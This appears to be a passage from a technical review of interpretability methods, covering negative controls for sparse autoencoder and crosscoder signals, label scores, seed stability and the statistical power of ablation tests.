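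The construction shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen. They differ from the failures Zhang and colleagues found with their hand-built network, where some checks tracked the known truth poorly. In this construction, each measure is exact, and the conflict would remain even with unlimited data and computing power.

A signal that selected the top row would rank first on infidelity but last on the other two measures. Success on one measure therefore doesn't show that a signal predicts faithfulness in general. A milder case occurred in the circuit competition, where Nikankin and colleagues' filter always improved performance but often moved circuits further from the model.

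Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because explanations often don't specify what is being claimed. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. They think an explanation's intended use should help determine which claim to test. They examine the notices in which US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons.

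In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
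| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either named problem. Testing factors one at a time would solve this, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then leaves the penalty in place, so both get a score of zero.

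## Control experiments: untrained networks and repeatable features without causal effect

A negative control is a version of an experiment in which the effect under study can't occur. Researchers testing a drug give some patients a dummy pill, and if those patients improve as much as the others, the improvement isn't evidence for the drug. Researchers can test a structural signal the same way, by measuring it on an untrained network, on a dictionary of random vectors, or on two copies of the same model. If the signal is as strong there as in the real case, something other than the effect under study must be producing it.

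The conclusion a control supports depends on what the researcher has removed. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still receives English text, so one of its features could fire only on "small". The label "the word small" would then be true. High label scores in such a model therefore mean that a high score isn't evidence of anything the model learned, not that the labels are false.

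### Explaining a model with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All weights, as they were before training |
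| Re-randomised | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained vectors for tokens |
| Noise control | Only the input, because a fresh random vector replaces a token's embedding each time the token occurs |

For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 random features and then took a fuzzing test. The fuzzing test is like the detection test, except that the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and must decide whether the feature fires on them.

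The curves for the trained and randomised models are close together, while the curve for the noise control is near chance. The 16 features shown in the paper from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model have an average AUROC of 0.85, and the first five from the noise control score between 0.46 and 0.57. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as explained variance, were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

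A little algebra suggests why. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the sparse code z is the same, so an SAE can still find it. Even with random embeddings, each token has the same vector wherever it occurs, so z can record which token it is. The noise control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which cause matters more.

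One measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. For each feature, the team worked out what share pₜ of its activation in the top examples fell on each token t, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on a single token, and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. Average entropy increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low at every layer of the randomised models, because most of their features fired on one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with a high label score, such as one in layer 20 that fired on the beginnings of surnames and scored 0.90.

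Entropy is a useful check on a whole SAE, but it would be a poor filter for labels, because trained models also have single-token features and their labels are often right. A simple feature can also get a bad label. In one re-randomised model, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

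In studies that used label scores to measure faithfulness, a signal that predicts those scores may therefore only be picking out features that fire on a single word. Seed stability did better on this control. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that it collapsed in an untrained GPT-2 whose labels still scored well.

### Randomising the SAE instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values, and in another, they froze the encoder vectors the same way. A milder version let each decoder vector move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

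The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. In one example, the editing test transfers feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
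| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Labels for the mild version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that current measures can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, their headline comparisons use the mild version, in which the decoders could still have learned a great deal. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. When the decoder is completely fixed, which is a stricter control, the trained SAE is clearly better at both reconstruction and editing.

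The probing test fails even the strict control. It picks the single feature that best detects a concept, such as the language of a text. Features from an SAE with a fixed random decoder did as well as those from a fully trained SAE (0.70 for both at one sparsity setting). In a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will track a given concept by chance.

Other researchers have started to use the fixed decoder as a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied numerical summaries of satellite data. On one dataset, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for the random decoder. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices in the labeling and scoring procedure strongly affect label scores, so researchers should label and score the control exactly as they do the real SAE.

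### How similar two random dictionaries are

Seed stability needs a control of its own, because the best match among thousands of candidates will look fairly good even if every vector is random. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, so a similarity above 0.3 is rare, at about 0.12% of pairs. But a feature with 1,000 candidates has this chance 1,000 times over:

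1 − (1 − 0.0012)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7

So about 70% of features would have a match above 0.3 in a random dictionary. The next table shows the typical similarity of the closest random vector.

| Features in the other dictionary | 20 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The rate of chance matches depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, chance can't explain matches above the usual threshold of 0.7. But if a group of features used only 20 dimensions, random vectors within those 20 would often match above the threshold. The unstable features in GPT-2 use about 450 dimensions, which is far too many for this to happen. Groups that use fewer dimensions would need a baseline of random vectors drawn from those same dimensions,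 much as Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer.

Two papers at ICML 2026 compared SAEs with random dictionaries of this kind. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when the decoder vectors from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value.

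*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random baseline (at most about 0.142 if the baseline is 0.140). The runs used little computing power and a stored set of activations. Longer training made the decoders more alike, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

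The experiments with fixed decoders help explain this. An encoder can choose useful combinations of random directions, so much of the reconstruction error disappears before the directions have to change. Korznikov and colleagues designed their mild version after noticing that the loss levels off while the decoder vectors are still near their starting values. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off could therefore mistake an unfinished SAE for evidence that the model has no reproducible features. Stopping too early can't account for all instability, because about 8% of GPT-2's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

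Dividing by the random value can make a lower similarity look better. Liu reports similarities 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value on Pythia-410M, compared with 2.44 times for the small transformer. But with Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions and the dictionary sizes Liu used, the random value would be at most about 0.13. The similarity itself must then be below about 0.6, which is less than the small transformer's 0.73. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, avoids this confusion by reporting the raw similarity next to the baseline from random dictionaries of the same size.

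A score can also be misleadingly far above the baseline because the runs share parts of their training setup that random dictionaries don't. Liu found that similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, when training restarted features that had stopped firing, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. A common way to restart a feature is to point it at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly, so different runs may have chosen the same inputs. Shared starting weights may also have inflated the decoder similarities in McCann's experiments.

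### Features that return but have no detectable effect

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, often a model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature has one activation, computed from both models, but a separate decoder vector for each:

ĥ_base = D_base z

ĥ_tuned = D_tuned z

Researchers use it to find out what fine-tuning changed. A feature that matters for reconstructing only one model will have a long decoder vector there and a short one in the other. A common score is

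share in tuned model = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

If the two lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, which marks the feature as specific to the tuned model. A score near 0.5 means both models share the feature. Like the length of an ordinary SAE's decoder vector, the score is a structural signal computed directly from the weights.

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo tested whether such features explain what a model learned. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of a group of attempts. The training changed only a small set of added weights. They selected features with a high ν, their score for how specific a feature is to one model, and found that they reappeared in crosscoders trained with other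 seeds. The check covered non-lexical features, so it didn't depend on features that merely track particular words.

Fujisawa and Kondo then ablated the features in 100 paired trials, comparing the effect with that of ablating random features of matched magnitude, since removing anything large will disrupt a model. If the selected features were responsible for the new mathematical ability, removing them should have damaged it more than removing the random ones. They detected no such difference.

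Two further controls used the base model on both sides of the crosscoder.

| Left side | Right side | Features with high ν |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model, same text | None in any of 12 crosscoders |
| Base model | Base model, different text | 50 to 200 times as many as in the real comparison |
| Base model | Tuned model, same text | A much smaller number, which reappear across seeds |

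The middle row contains no second model, so none of its features can reflect fine-tuning, but they reappeared across seeds about as reliably as the features in the real comparison. This is because every run uses the same two sets of text, and the crosscoder learns the same differences between them. Recurrence across seeds therefore does not rule out an artefact that is present in the data for every run.

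The real comparison used the same text on both sides, so it can't have produced its features in exactly this way. In the first row, identical activations produced no such features, so the high-ν features probably reflect a difference between the two models' activations. But the ablation did not show that this difference makes the tuned model better at mathematics.

### How small an effect could the test have found?

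An experiment with 100 trials can miss sizable effects. Suppose we measure whether the model answers each of 100 problems correctly, and removing the selected features gives a different result from removing random ones on 20 of them. If the two removals did equal damage, those 20 would split about evenly. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the split is 15 to 5 or wider, which means a gap of at least 10 percentage points in accuracy.

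If the true gap were 5 points, a test like this would detect it less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 625 problems. Even if the disagreements split evenly, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 9 points in either direction. These figures depend on the assumed 20 disagreements. Measuring a finer outcome, such as the probability of the right answer, could make the test more sensitive.

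So the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, and the title's wording, "not detectably task-causal", is right. To show that the features don't matter, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small an effect they would ignore, then collect enough trials to rule out anything bigger. Fujisawa and Kondo conclude only that high ν and seed stability together are insufficient evidence of a causal role, which the base-model controls would support whatever the ablation had shown.

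Other crosscoder studies have found features with causal effects. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, worked with ten fine-tuned models, each with one narrow peculiarity, such as a false belief or a toxic persona. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these changes, because a rare, small shift contributes little to reconstruction error. The team therefore added a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

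‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) z‖²

For this term, they allowed only features outside a reserved shared group to contribute. They ranked those features by relative decoder length, took the top three for each model, and steered with them. They report reproducible changes in the expected behaviour in all the settings. A similar signal thus led to causally relevant features when fine-tuning had implanted one specific behaviour. Better mathematical reasoning may instead be spread over many small changes, which would make it harder to find and ablate.

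Steering is also an easier test to pass than ablation. It shows that pushing along a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce it.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues report that a small set of features specific to the tuned model controls its ability to call software tools. Passing the tuned model's activations through a crosscoder raised its rate of correct tool calls from 19% to 50%, averaged over 48 crosscoders. But the rate rose by 32.9 percentage points with ordinary crosscoders and by 30.5 with crosscoders that reserve features for each model, so the gain doesn't depend on reserving features. Attributing the gain to particular features requires intervening on them, preferably with interventions on random features of the same size for comparison.

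### Which signals pass which controls

A measure passes a control if its value in the control clearly differs from its value in the real case. This table includes label scores because many studies use them to judge structural signals.

| Measure | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | Model with random weights | Fails |
| Label score | Random vector for each occurrence of a token | Passes |
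| Label score | Decoder kept near its random start | Fails |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Model with random weights | Passes, mainly in later layers |
| Seed stability | Untrained GPT-2 | Passes |
| Decoder similarity across seeds | Random dictionaries | Passes only after enough training |
| Seed stability of model-specific features | One model, two sets of text | Fails |
| Specificity to one model | One model, same text | Passes |
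| Specificity to one model | One model, two sets of text | Fails |
| Specificity and seed stability, as signs of a causal role | Ablating random features of matched magnitude | No detectable difference |

Seed stability has the best record for showing that a trained model contains structure an untrained one lacks. It fails when the structure comes from how researchers collected the data. Many other signals, including crowding and the scores for attribution graphs, still need comparable tests on randomised models.

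None of these controls changes the label while keeping the feature the same. Suppose a researcher swaps the labels of two equally stable features, one that fires on legal language and one that fires on recipes. Both labels would then be false, and their detection scores should fall. But the features' seed stability, crowding and firing frequency would not change, so statistics like these can't distinguish a true label from a false one on the same feature. At most, they can predict which features a particular labelling procedure tends to get right, and a better procedure could change that relationship. Connections are an exception, because a researcher can compare a feature's label with the labels of the features that feed into it. The label "recipes" would fit badly on a feature driven by features labelled "court", "plaintiff" and "statute".
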